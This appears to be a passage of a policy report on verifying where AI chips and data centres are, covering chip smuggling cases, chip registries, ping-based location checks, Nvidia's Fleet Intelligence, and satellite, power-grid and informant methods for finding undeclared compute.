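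The two largest cases may also overlap. Epoch AI treated them as separate in April 2026, but in December prosecutors added a Chinese executive to the Super Micro case and alleged that he had used his companies to hide server orders for Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). If both entries include some of the same servers, Epoch AI has counted those servers twice. One defendant in the Super Micro case pleaded guilty in November, but prosecutors have not yet proved most of their allegations in court.

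Trade statistics also support the case for large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips at the average price in the Super Micro case, about $31,000 per chip. This is not a reliable estimate of the number smuggled, because countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

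Customs records also give a rough idea of where AI chips went overall. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there.

Public trade and procurement records show much less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million in three years of trade data, and 56 restricted chips in six months of Chinese procurement records. It says these figures almost certainly understate the total, because it counted only chips that the documents named.

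### Old chips and Chinese chips

If a registry opened in January 2027, about 53 million H100-equivalents would already have been sold, on the growth path described earlier. BIS has export records for some of them, but these list past shipments, not what each site holds today, and most owners don't have to keep an inventory for BIS. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records and compare them with the stocks that owners declare. Scher and Thiergart would add inspections to establish a starting count.

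Any mistake in that count would stay in the registry. If the count missed 3% of the old chips, the share Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China, that would be about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much compute as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that tracing the remaining owners would leave about a million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then unaccounted for. The smuggled chips would be especially hard to register. Selling them is legal in China, but their owners would have to admit to holding illegally exported goods, and they might refuse unless the United States promised not to punish them.

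Foreign governments can't use the sales records of TSMC or Nvidia to track chips made in China. ChinaTalk estimates that ten Chinese designers had produced about 904,000 H100-equivalents (range 560,000 to 1.1 million). The estimate relies on company reports and Epoch AI's figures for Huawei, and it leaves out the smallest firms because they publish no specifications. ChinaTalk is also unsure whether Chinese chips perform as well as their makers claim. The Chinese government could demand exact production figures from all these companies, but a rival government would have to decide whether to believe the figures.

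The rival would find the total number of chips produced hardest to verify. Spot checks can't reveal chips that a state left out of the registry from the start. The rival would need evidence that the other state doesn't control, such as reports from its own inspectors at the factories or sales figures from suppliers in other countries. China could compare Nvidia's production with records from memory makers in South Korea and from TSMC in Taiwan, if it trusted companies so exposed to US pressure. For a Huawei chip with Chinese memory, almost all the records would be Chinese, so the United States would need access to the factories.

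A rival country might not have to search for secret factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think a plant able to make frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to hide, though they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Scher and colleagues add that even a classified government project has probably bought its chips through traceable channels. But their draft treaty would give complete sales records only to each country's own authorities, while foreign inspectors would see limited samples. Inspectors could use these samples to find errors in the records, but not to show that the records were complete.

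## How can a chip's location be checked after it is sold?

Sales records show where a chip was meant to go, but a buyer can take delivery in one country and ship the server to another months later. A monitor therefore has to keep checking where the chip is. BIS has had no reliable way to follow a chip after export, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The two leading proposals for checking a chip's location are to send inspectors and to measure how quickly the chip replies to messages over the internet.

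### Distance from delay

Ping-based location verification works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a short message, called a ping, and times the reply. During that time, t, the signal has to reach the chip and come back, so:

distance ≤ v × t / 2

Here v is the highest speed at which the signal could have travelled. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, the limit is 1,500 km. A cautious monitor would use the 1,500 km limit, because radio and satellite links carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum.

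Any time the chip spends preparing its reply counts as travel time. If it needs 5 milliseconds, its maximum possible distance through fibre grows by 500 km. Congestion, detours and an owner who deliberately sends the traffic through a distant relay also lengthen the delay, but nothing can shorten it below the physical minimum. An owner can therefore slow the replies from a chip in Singapore until China can't be ruled out, but can't make a chip in China reply fast enough to pass as one in Singapore.

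In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Suppose the chip is in Johor, and a server across the strait in Singapore sends it a message and times the reply. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and light needs more than 13 milliseconds to get there and back, so a reply within 13 milliseconds can't have come from China. If the reply takes only 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 450 km of the server, an area that includes Johor, Kuala Lumpur and a large part of Sumatra. One server is therefore enough to rule out China, but not to identify the city the chip is in.

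*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), worked out the idea for AI chips. It treats showing that a chip is not in a particular country and finding where the chip is as separate problems. It considers the first solvable in the near future with software alone, at a cost of less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which is less than the price of one rack-scale system. The second still has several unresolved parts.

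### How the measurement works

A later design paper with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on IAPS's work and on interviews with seven professors. It describes a network of "landmark" servers, which the monitor could rent from cloud companies. The procedure is roughly this:

1. The owner opens the data centre's firewall to the landmark servers, since normal security settings would block the pings.
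2. The chip connects to one server and identifies itself with a secret key and a certificate that its maker issued during manufacturing.
3. That server passes the chip's network address to other servers near the place where the owner says the chip is.
4. Each server sends an unpredictable number as a challenge. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server times the round trip on its own clock.
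5. Each server repeats the ping, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest delay, which suffered least from congestion.
6. The servers convert their delays into distances and combine them.
7. They repeat the whole measurement over hours or days, and flag the chip only if the results remain suspicious.

Because the number is unpredictable, the owner can't prepare a reply in advance. The signature shows that the reply came from this chip, not a decoy closer to the server. Most AI chips can't run the exchange themselves, so the ordinary processor in the same machine has to relay the messages. If that processor could copy the chip's key, it could reply on the chip's behalf from somewhere else.

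Using several servers can narrow the area where the chip could be. Suppose two servers are 1,000 km apart, and the chip replies to one in 6 milliseconds and to the other in 5. If the signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, the chip must be within 600 km of the first server and 500 km of the second. These circles overlap in a lens 100 km wide and about 460 km long. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the radii are 900 and 750 km, and the overlap is 650 km wide and 1,300 km long. A third server in another direction would rule out part of the overlap.

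Signals in real networks travel slower than either speed, so researchers replace the physical limit with a measured one. The landmark servers, whose locations the monitor knows, ping one another to measure how far a signal usually travels in a given time. The design paper favours a method by Sheng and colleagues that sets the limit so that about 95% of the observed distances fall below it. This gives a smaller area but loses the certainty of the physical limit. A chip can now appear to be elsewhere even if its owner reported its location truthfully, so the last step is to repeat the measurement before accusing anyone.

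In European tests, Kohls and Diaz achieved accuracy of about 100 km with 80 landmarks chosen from a network of 3,500 machines. Sheng and colleagues achieved similar accuracy in the United States with 450. IAPS puts the accuracy of delay-based methods in general at 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and conditions.

A location estimate with an error of 100 km is usually good enough to identify the country, but a circle of that radius may contain dozens of data centres. Pings can therefore show that a declared address is plausible, but can't confirm it. To count compute as located, a monitor still needs an inspection or other evidence about the building itself.

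Pings are better at showing that something has changed than at showing exactly where a chip is. IAPS suggests recording how long a chip normally takes to reply and investigating if that time suddenly changes. A new internet route can cause the same change as moving the chip, so the change alone doesn't prove smuggling.

### Where pings fail

The method requires keys that the owner can't extract, enough servers in the right places, and chips that are switched on and connected. Protecting the keys is a matter of chip design, and a state with physical access to a chip has the best chance of defeating that protection. The other two requirements cause problems even when the keys are safe.

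One difficulty is telling which side of a border a chip is on. Taiwan is only about 130 km from mainland China at the narrowest point of the strait, and light crosses that distance and returns in less than a millisecond, so a small detour in the network could add more delay than the crossing itself. The design paper recommends a denser network of landmarks near such borders, or an antenna that receives authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo navigation satellites. In countries with less developed networks, internet providers may send even domestic traffic through a foreign exchange, which makes chips look farther away than they are.

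A well-funded owner might also have a private line that is faster than the public routes used to set the measured limit. The chip could then appear closer than it is, though never closer than the physical limit allows. IAPS says moderately and highly advanced adversaries could manipulate delay-based methods, but it expects most others not to try. It thinks a chip registry would make large-scale location faking impractical for almost anyone except a state. The landmark servers also need protection, although Sheng and colleagues' method still works if an attacker controls some of them.

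Most smugglers would find it easier to leave the software uninstalled than to fake a chip's location. A chip in a crate or in a data centre with no internet connection can't reply to a ping either. A missing reply is therefore useful to a monitor only if somebody keeps a list of the chips that should reply and follows up when one doesn't. The design paper proposes that owners report when they resell or retire a chip. It also raises the possibility of chips that slow themselves down after failed checks, but only once the system has proved accurate.

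Some legitimate sites will always be offline. The Chip Security Act is a US bill that would require location verification. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, supports it partly because companies could choose periodic on-site audits for offline sites instead.

A correct location may also reveal little about who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or could belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a fair objection to treating location as proof of compliance, but a weaker one to the narrower aim of finding chips that have left the country they were sold to. The article also says that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, but checking every week or two would be enough to find smuggled servers.

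### Pings or inspectors?

The most systematic comparison comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Jacob Feldgoise, who described the findings to Tavenner, conducted it with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They examined five types of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

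CSET requires a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification meet all four criteria. None of the other methods is secure enough, and some are also not accurate or verifiable enough.

A location check has to be hard to fake as well as accurate. According to IAPS, GPS can locate a device to within 3 to 100 metres, and methods based on mobile phone masts or wifi routers can do so to within 50 to 500 metres in most cities. Pings are far less precise than either. But a GPS receiver works out its own position and then reports it, and equipment to feed it a false signal can cost as little as $200. Satellite signals may also not reach the inside of a data centre. In a ping-based system, the landmark server does the timing, so the monitor doesn't have to rely on a position reported by the owner's equipment.

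CSET then compared the two methods that had passed in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections never detected more chips per dollar than pings. Because this held in every scenario, it is unlikely to depend on a single assumption, such as the price of an inspection. However, it does not show that pings would catch most smuggled chips, since a cheap method can find more chips per dollar and still miss many of them. Feldgoise says that ping-based verification has serious limitations and that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling it would deter. He expects it to help by giving BIS leads to investigate and by forcing smugglers to spend money on evading it.

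In a report published by IAPS, Avellar and Grunewald ask what the US government could have working within about a year. They consider three ways of checking a chip's location.

| Method | Advantage | Weakness | Meets CSET's criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Effective | Costly and labour-intensive | Yes |
| Video inspection | Needs fewer resources than a visit | The owner can stage it or use AI to fake the feed | No |
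| Ping-based verification | Near-real-time information at fairly low cost | Shows little while chips are in transit or storage | Yes |

The two studies disagree about using video to verify location. CSET would not accept it, while Avellar and Grunewald would keep it as a second step. In their plan, routine pings would cover all the chips, and an anomaly would lead to a video call or a visit. They argue that a check can be useful even if smugglers can evade it, as long as evading it raises their costs. Both positions make sense for export controls, where the aim is to make smuggling harder. Under an agreement between rival states, a video feed that one side can fake would be of very little use.

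Another drawback of inspections is the time between them. If chips leave a site the day after a yearly visit, nobody may notice for twelve months, whereas pings could reveal their absence within days. In twelve months, 20,000 H100s could complete five training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the 8-bit precision and 40% of peak speed assumed in the earlier example, or two at 16-bit precision, which halves the chips' peak speed.

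Each method can also catch problems that the other misses. The dummy servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case may have looked real to the people counting them, but a machine without a working chip could not have signed a challenge. But an inspector can find chips that are switched off, read their serial numbers and confirm the address. CSET recommends inspections for this kind of follow-up.

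Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS, the exporting companies or independent auditors accredited by BIS could carry out site inspections, though no such accreditation exists yet. They doubt that BIS can take on much more by itself, and expect it to remain short of resources even if Congress approves the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for the agency for the 2027 fiscal year. Nvidia already checks some customers' sites after delivery and says it will continue.

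### What Nvidia's software does

In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. An Nvidia official quoted in *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report published by The Star, said the software would time the communication between a chip and Nvidia's servers and would be about as accurate as other internet-based location services. Customers would install it themselves. Nvidia publicly presented the software as an opt-in service for keeping data centres running well. The company also stressed that its chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

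Nvidia made its free Fleet Intelligence service generally available in May 2026. A small program on each server sends Nvidia data about the chips' temperature, power use, errors and workload. Nvidia says the program can read this information but can't change any settings. The program's source code is public, so outsiders can check this claim.

Fleet Intelligence also performs attestation. The chip measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the result with a key that Nvidia can verify. Nvidia's servers then compare the result with the expected values, daily or on request. This shows that a particular genuine chip is replying, which is the first half of what a ping-based system needs. The service supports three generations of chips: Hopper (the H100 and H200), Blackwell and the new Vera Rubin. However, Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, a page of its technical manual, states that attestation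 is available only on Blackwell and newer chips, so Hopper owners get the health data without it.

The public documentation is much less clear about the location check. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, customers sort their machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre, a state or a country. In the newer version, as described in Nvidia's *Inventory*, the program on the customer's server supplies the zone name, and a machine without a zone name appears as "Unassigned". Neither manual describes measuring delay. The list of monitored data that Nvidia (2026) published with the source code includes network usage but not location.

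On this evidence, a server appears under "Singapore" because its operator typed in that label. But on 30 November 2026, Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as a tool customers can use to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia may be using the delay-based check it described to Reuters without documenting it in these manuals, or it may be relying on customers' labels and its own site visits. The difference matters because a smuggler can type a false label in seconds.

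In the same announcement, Nvidia said it will require Fleet Intelligence, which had been voluntary, for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The requirement seems aimed at customers like Megaspeed, the Singapore company with 50,000 missing chips. It doesn't cover US cloud companies or foreign buyers that aren't neoclouds.

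Licensing could spread the software further. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US server company with a hub in Malaysia, said his firm would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval for chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). BIS now requires export licences for Malaysia and four other countries, so it could make the software a condition of each licence without a new law.

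### How much a software update could cover

Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and chips designed by Google and Amazon make up much of the rest. Nvidia can't update those companies' chips or Huawei's, so any software that Nvidia alone provides could cover at most roughly Nvidia's share of the compute.

The figures given earlier suggest, as a rough estimate, that companies will have bought about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, 35 million of them from Nvidia. Nvidia's total is 60 per cent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, or 12 million, plus the 23 million that Epoch AI expects it to ship this year. About 30.5 million H100-equivalents will support attestation, assuming that nearly all of this year's 23 million are Blackwell or newer. The other 7.5 million are the 3 million Blackwells that Huang said Nvidia had shipped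 by October 2025.

| Chips at the end of 2026 | H100-equivalents | Share of 53 million |
|---|---|---|
| All Nvidia chips | 35 million | 66% |
| Nvidia chips that support attestation | 30 million | 57% |
| Chips enrolled in Fleet Intelligence | 0.1–0.25 million | 0.2–0.5% |

The last row is based on Nvidia's statement that the service covers over 100,000 data centre GPUs. The lower figure applies if they are all H100s, and the upper figure if they are all Blackwells. More than half of the world's AI compute could support a signed location check without new hardware, but well under 1% is enrolled in the service that might provide one.

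Extending attestation to Hopper would allow location checks on about 4 million more H100-equivalents. Transformer reports that delay-based verification has worked in a demonstration with H100s, and in 2025 an Nvidia official said that the company was examining options for older chips. Hopper's share of the world's stock is shrinking, and will be less than 2% if the stock reaches 265 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028. But the H100s and H200s already sold include many of the smuggled chips, whose owners are the least likely to install an update.

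The 57% figure is also an upper limit because it includes chips that are offline, still in crates or owned by people or companies that refuse to take part. Nvidia didn't say in its announcement when the new requirement starts, whether it applies to chips that neoclouds already own, or what happens to a company that stops reporting. It is also impossible to tell from public data how much compute the requirement will add, because the number of Nvidia chips that foreign neoclouds own isn't public.

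A rival state would also object to relying on Nvidia at every step. Nvidia issues the certificates, runs the service that checks the signatures and, in the design it described to Reuters, operates the servers that time the replies. BIS may accept this arrangement, but China would have to trust an American company. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, The Star reported. If several countries ran the landmark servers, the timing would no longer depend on Nvidia, but the signatures still would. For Huawei's chips, the United States would have to rely on keys issued by a Chinese company.

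## Can undeclared data centres be found?

Registries and location checks cover only declared chips, so a monitor has to find undeclared ones by looking for the buildings they run in. The largest AI data centres are easy to detect because they use as much electricity as a city, turn almost all of it into heat and take a year or more to build. Small sites are harder to detect, since a hundred chips fit in a shipping container.

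### What gives a data centre away

To find data centres in satellite images, analysts look for a combination of three features, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The first is rectangular cooling units with fans on top, either on the roof or around the building. The second is a row of backup generators, usually diesel, beside the building, and the third is a nearby substation that connects the site to the grid. A building of similar size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, the Federation of American Scientists notes. The pattern varies between countries. In China and the United Arab Emirates, for example, the substation may be indoors.

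Some signs are visible from space, while others require help from the country being searched:

| Sign | How a monitor could observe it | Does the host state have to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling plant, generators, substation | Satellite images | No |
| Construction | Repeated satellite images | No |
| Waste heat | Infrared satellite images | No |
| Fine detail of equipment | Aircraft or drones | Yes, to allow flights |
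| Permits and company statements | Public records | No, but someone has to publish them |
| Orders for specialised parts | Suppliers' records | Not if the supplier is abroad |
| Electricity use | Utility meters | Yes |
| Vibration and noise | Sensors on the ground nearby | Usually |
| Staff | Interviews and whistleblowers | No, but it can put the staff in danger |

Infrared images may help find undeclared data centres because chips run, and need cooling, day and night. Scher and Thiergart expect an active data centre to stay within a narrow temperature range while other buildings warm and cool. They think monitors could have both ordinary and infrared satellite surveillance working in under a year, though this is a judgement about readiness and doesn't measure how often the surveillance would succeed.

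They also doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Epoch AI is more confident, because AI chips pack so much power into a building that they need unusually large cooling systems. At Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI counted two of the three zones as AI sites and left out the third because it lacked the cooling capacity for AI work.

### What public researchers have found

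Epoch AI's searches for data centres usually start with a tip. When the *New York Times* reported that Amazon was building data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers knew only which county they were in. They scanned satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because they matched an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

Searching without a tip costs much more. The Federation of American Scientists reports that commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at $15, imaging all of China once would cost about $144 million. A searcher could start with free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which show land clearing and new buildings at a resolution of ten metres. They could then buy sharper images only of suspicious places. The Federation still considers publicly available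 imagery poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch and better for following construction at known sites.

To estimate a site's size, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and measures their fans. It uses the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat the units can remove, and from that how much power the computing equipment draws. Dividing that power by the amount each chip needs gives the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI believes 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The method can go badly wrong if researchers misidentify the equipment. They initially put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an implausible 1.5 gigawatts because they mistook air-cooled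 condensers for cooling towers.

The number of chips is less certain than the power, because the images don't show which chips are inside. A building that supplies 100 megawatts to its computing equipment would hold about 124,000 H100-equivalents if it were as efficient as OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, but about 48,000 if it were as efficient as Horinger.

Horinger shows how much outsiders can learn about a site in China. Builders started clearing the land in October 2023. In June 2025, Epoch AI concluded that the first building was operating, because coloured smears in a satellite image showed that its cooling fans were turning. Later evidence included water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. By August 2026, three buildings were running. But Huawei and the local authorities weren't trying to hide the campus. Construction began with an official ceremony, and Epoch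 AI relied on a local government announcement to estimate when a fourth building would open.

The first building at Horinger took 20 months from land clearing to operation. At that pace, builders would have to clear the land by about April 2027 to open a new site in December 2028. A monitor would have more than a year to notice the site before any chips were running.

Images can also expose false statements about known sites. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished that month and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, photographs from a chartered aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15.

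On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the AI compute in operation worldwide (90% range: 30 to 79%), up from 44% in September and about 15% in November 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten still used the 15% figure in July 2026. They applied it to the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, although Epoch AI had calculated it from the earlier total of roughly 15 million.

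If growth has followed the path described earlier and installation takes three months, about 42 million H100-equivalents would be running now. Epoch AI's database would cover about 19 million of them, leaving 23 million at sites it doesn't list. Most of these are probably in ordinary commercial data centres. Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites, leaves out most that opened before 2024, and acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of compute. It also has trouble measuring some buildings with no obvious external cooling, including Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

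The chance of finding a secret site could therefore be lower or higher than 46%. It could be lower because most of the companies in the database announce their projects and apply for public permits. It could be higher because Epoch AI has not tried to find everything and lacks the classified images, intercepted messages and informants that an intelligence agency has. Nobody outside those agencies knows how much more they have located.

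### How detection weakens with size

Koopmanschap and Barten offer the most detailed public analysis of how small a site can be before monitors are likely to miss it. They divide enforcing an AI agreement into three problems: preventing violations at monitored facilities, making sure that new chips go only to those facilities, and finding existing undeclared chips. They compared eight proposals and found that facilities already under monitoring received the most attention. Two of the eight included no method for finding hidden facilities.

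They then asked whether each problem becomes unsolvable as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitored facilities would remain manageable, since inspectors can check chips individually and cut the power as a last resort. New chips would also remain traceable while only a few factories can make them. Hidden facilities are the exception, because small ones look like ordinary buildings:

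| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Yes, and hiding it would be difficult |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Usually |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels | Much less reliably |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No |

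Data centres below 10 megawatts are harder to detect mainly because their cooling equipment is less distinctive. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but may need cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. A 1-megawatt facility can use the same cooling equipment as a supermarket or an office block.

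The number of sites to check rises steeply as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount because it misses facilities in China. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000. An intelligence agency could plausibly examine a thousand sites one by one, but 30,000 would be much harder.

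The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold comes from a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). Four misses are too few to show that small sites can't be detected, because a classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

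The perfect score above the line is also weaker evidence than it seems. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of larger sites in the sample. If there were 20, a classifier that missed one site in ten would have a 12% chance of finding them all. The score also doesn't count false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a country with a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their line rests on this single analysis, and that more effort or secret methods might reveal smaller sites.

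A 10-megawatt site is large enough to matter. Under the assumptions used earlier, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 145 days. If computation per watt keeps rising by about a third a year, a 10-megawatt site built at the end of 2028 will hold about 1.8 times as many H100-equivalents as one built today. Sites just below a fixed 10-megawatt detection limit could therefore hold more and more compute without being detected.

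All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if someone is, monitors can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### Following the electricity

Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect electricity records to reveal a site that uses 100 kilowatts, because many ordinary businesses use as much around the clock. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more optimistic, even about a cluster of 16 H100s, the smallest in the analysis. With cooling, that cluster uses about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. It is roughly the largest that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered.

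Parshall looks at how steady a customer's power use is, as well as how large. The load factor, which is average power use divided by peak use, measures this steadiness. Most businesses close at night, so their load factor is about 0.5, whereas that of a cluster training models day and night is close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings that used more than 50 kilowatts on average, only six had a typical load factor above 0.9. If the same share applied to the roughly 492,000 US buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 to visit. A national model of the building stock suggests they would have fewer than ten.

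Either number would be manageable, but the true number could be higher. The 796 buildings are not a representative sample, and Parshall leaves out meters that don't belong to buildings, such as those at pumping stations. Koopmanschap and Barten list other customers with steady loads, including cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and cold stores.

Utilities can also detect electricity that no customer's meter records. The power entering a local line should equal the total on its customers' meters, plus small losses. A gap of 26 kilowatts may mean that someone is taking power without a working meter. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used this method against illegal cannabis growers, who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year in the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that each grower used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as a 16-chip cluster, and reports that BC Hydro cut the theft by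 more than 80%.

Power data may not reveal a cluster that shares a meter with a much larger business. For this case, Parshall calculates how many random inspections would be needed. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over two years would take about 130 clusters of 16 chips, and about 235,000 US sites use enough power to host one. Each visit therefore has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding a cluster, and the chance of finding at least one after *n* visits is:

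1 − (1 − 130/235,000)ⁿ

This reaches 95% after about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year. US workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. A smaller run is harder to catch because it uses fewer sites. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 13 clusters, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year. These figures assume that inspectors always find the servers when they visit the right site. If they found them only half the time, they would need about twice as many visits.

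Parshall's method is designed for a government searching its own country. It depends on trustworthy meter data and doesn't cover power generated off the grid. The US government could use it to look for a private company's secret training run, but not for a Chinese government project unless China gave it access to the meters and sites. A government searching a rival's territory would have to rely mainly on satellites and intelligence, so the 10-megawatt line is the more relevant estimate for an international agreement.

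### How large could a hidden cluster be?

Sales figures can also be used to estimate the most compute that could be hidden. About 4.5 million of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 have no identified owner in Epoch AI's data, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would cut this to about a million. They argue that no hidden cluster could be larger than that, because there would be no other chips to put in it.

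The argument assumes that a chip can't be hidden if its owner is known. But Epoch AI estimates ownership from revenue and spending, without tracing individual chips to buildings. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a company of that size could build a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents by secretly moving 2% of its chips. A company is unlikely to do this if it fears its own government, but less unlikely if the government is helping it. The ownership figures are also too imprecise to support such a tight limit, since Epoch AI's 90% range for Google's TPUs alone is 1.4 million H100-equivalents wide.

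Chips in China are a bigger problem for the estimate. The 4.5 million includes 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese customers without naming companies, and outsiders have few independent records of Chinese production to check that figure against. Even if monitors traced all the other chips, these alone would account for the whole million. ChinaTalk's higher estimate of 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China includes smuggled chips. If the Chinese government wanted to hide a cluster, 1.8 million would be a safer upper limit than Koopmanschap and Barten's million.

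| What the limit includes | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate | 1 million |
| All chips in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones | 1.8 million |
| All chips without a named owner at the end of 2025 | 4.5 million |
| Same unaccounted share (5%) of a 265 million stock at the end of 2028 | 13 million |

The last row shows what would happen if record-keeping didn't improve. Koopmanschap and Barten assume instead that an agreement would keep all new chips under control, so the hidden amount would stop growing. To confirm this for chips made in China, foreign monitors would need access to the factories. Epoch AI expects memory shortages to limit Huawei's output, but it also expects the ratio of Nvidia's usable high-bandwidth memory supply to Huawei's to fall from 73 in 2026 to 11 in 2028. If Huawei produced twice as much in 2028 as Epoch AI expects, the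 extra output would be about a million H100-equivalents, as much as Koopmanschap and Barten's entire limit.

A single cluster of a million H100-equivalents would be very hard to hide, because a site that size would be visible from space. The largest known AI data centre by compute, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and draws 946 megawatts. But the same chips could be split among 100 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each, all close to the limit of satellite detection. The one-million figure is therefore more useful as a rough limit on total hidden compute than on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

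### Informants and intelligence services

Whistleblowers and suppliers can reveal a project even if its buildings look ordinary. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) argues that whistleblower programmes could still work if a developer spread its training over many small clusters, which are hard to find by searching for large facilities. It also proposes asking data centre suppliers for information, since a site needs many specialised components besides chips.

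Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful about finding small facilities, because such facilities employ fewer people. Both views can be right if a large project uses many small sites. Parshall estimates that 130 clusters would need one or two full-time technicians just to keep the servers running, and electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual. A single small site would involve only a few of these people.

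The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many insiders it has. If each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 63% with 100 insiders and 18% with 20. The 1% is invented, and the real figure would depend on how safe it was to speak. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore recommends secure channels for reporting secret AI projects, including anonymous ones. An employee of a private company could use them with some legal protection, while someone on a secret government project might risk prison or worse.

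The same paper suggests that intelligence agencies start with people and organisations likely to do forbidden research. Agencies could interview researchers and those close to them, intercept communications, and look for unusual hiring or chip rentals in financial records. They could also run sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a secret project or chip owners willing to supply one.

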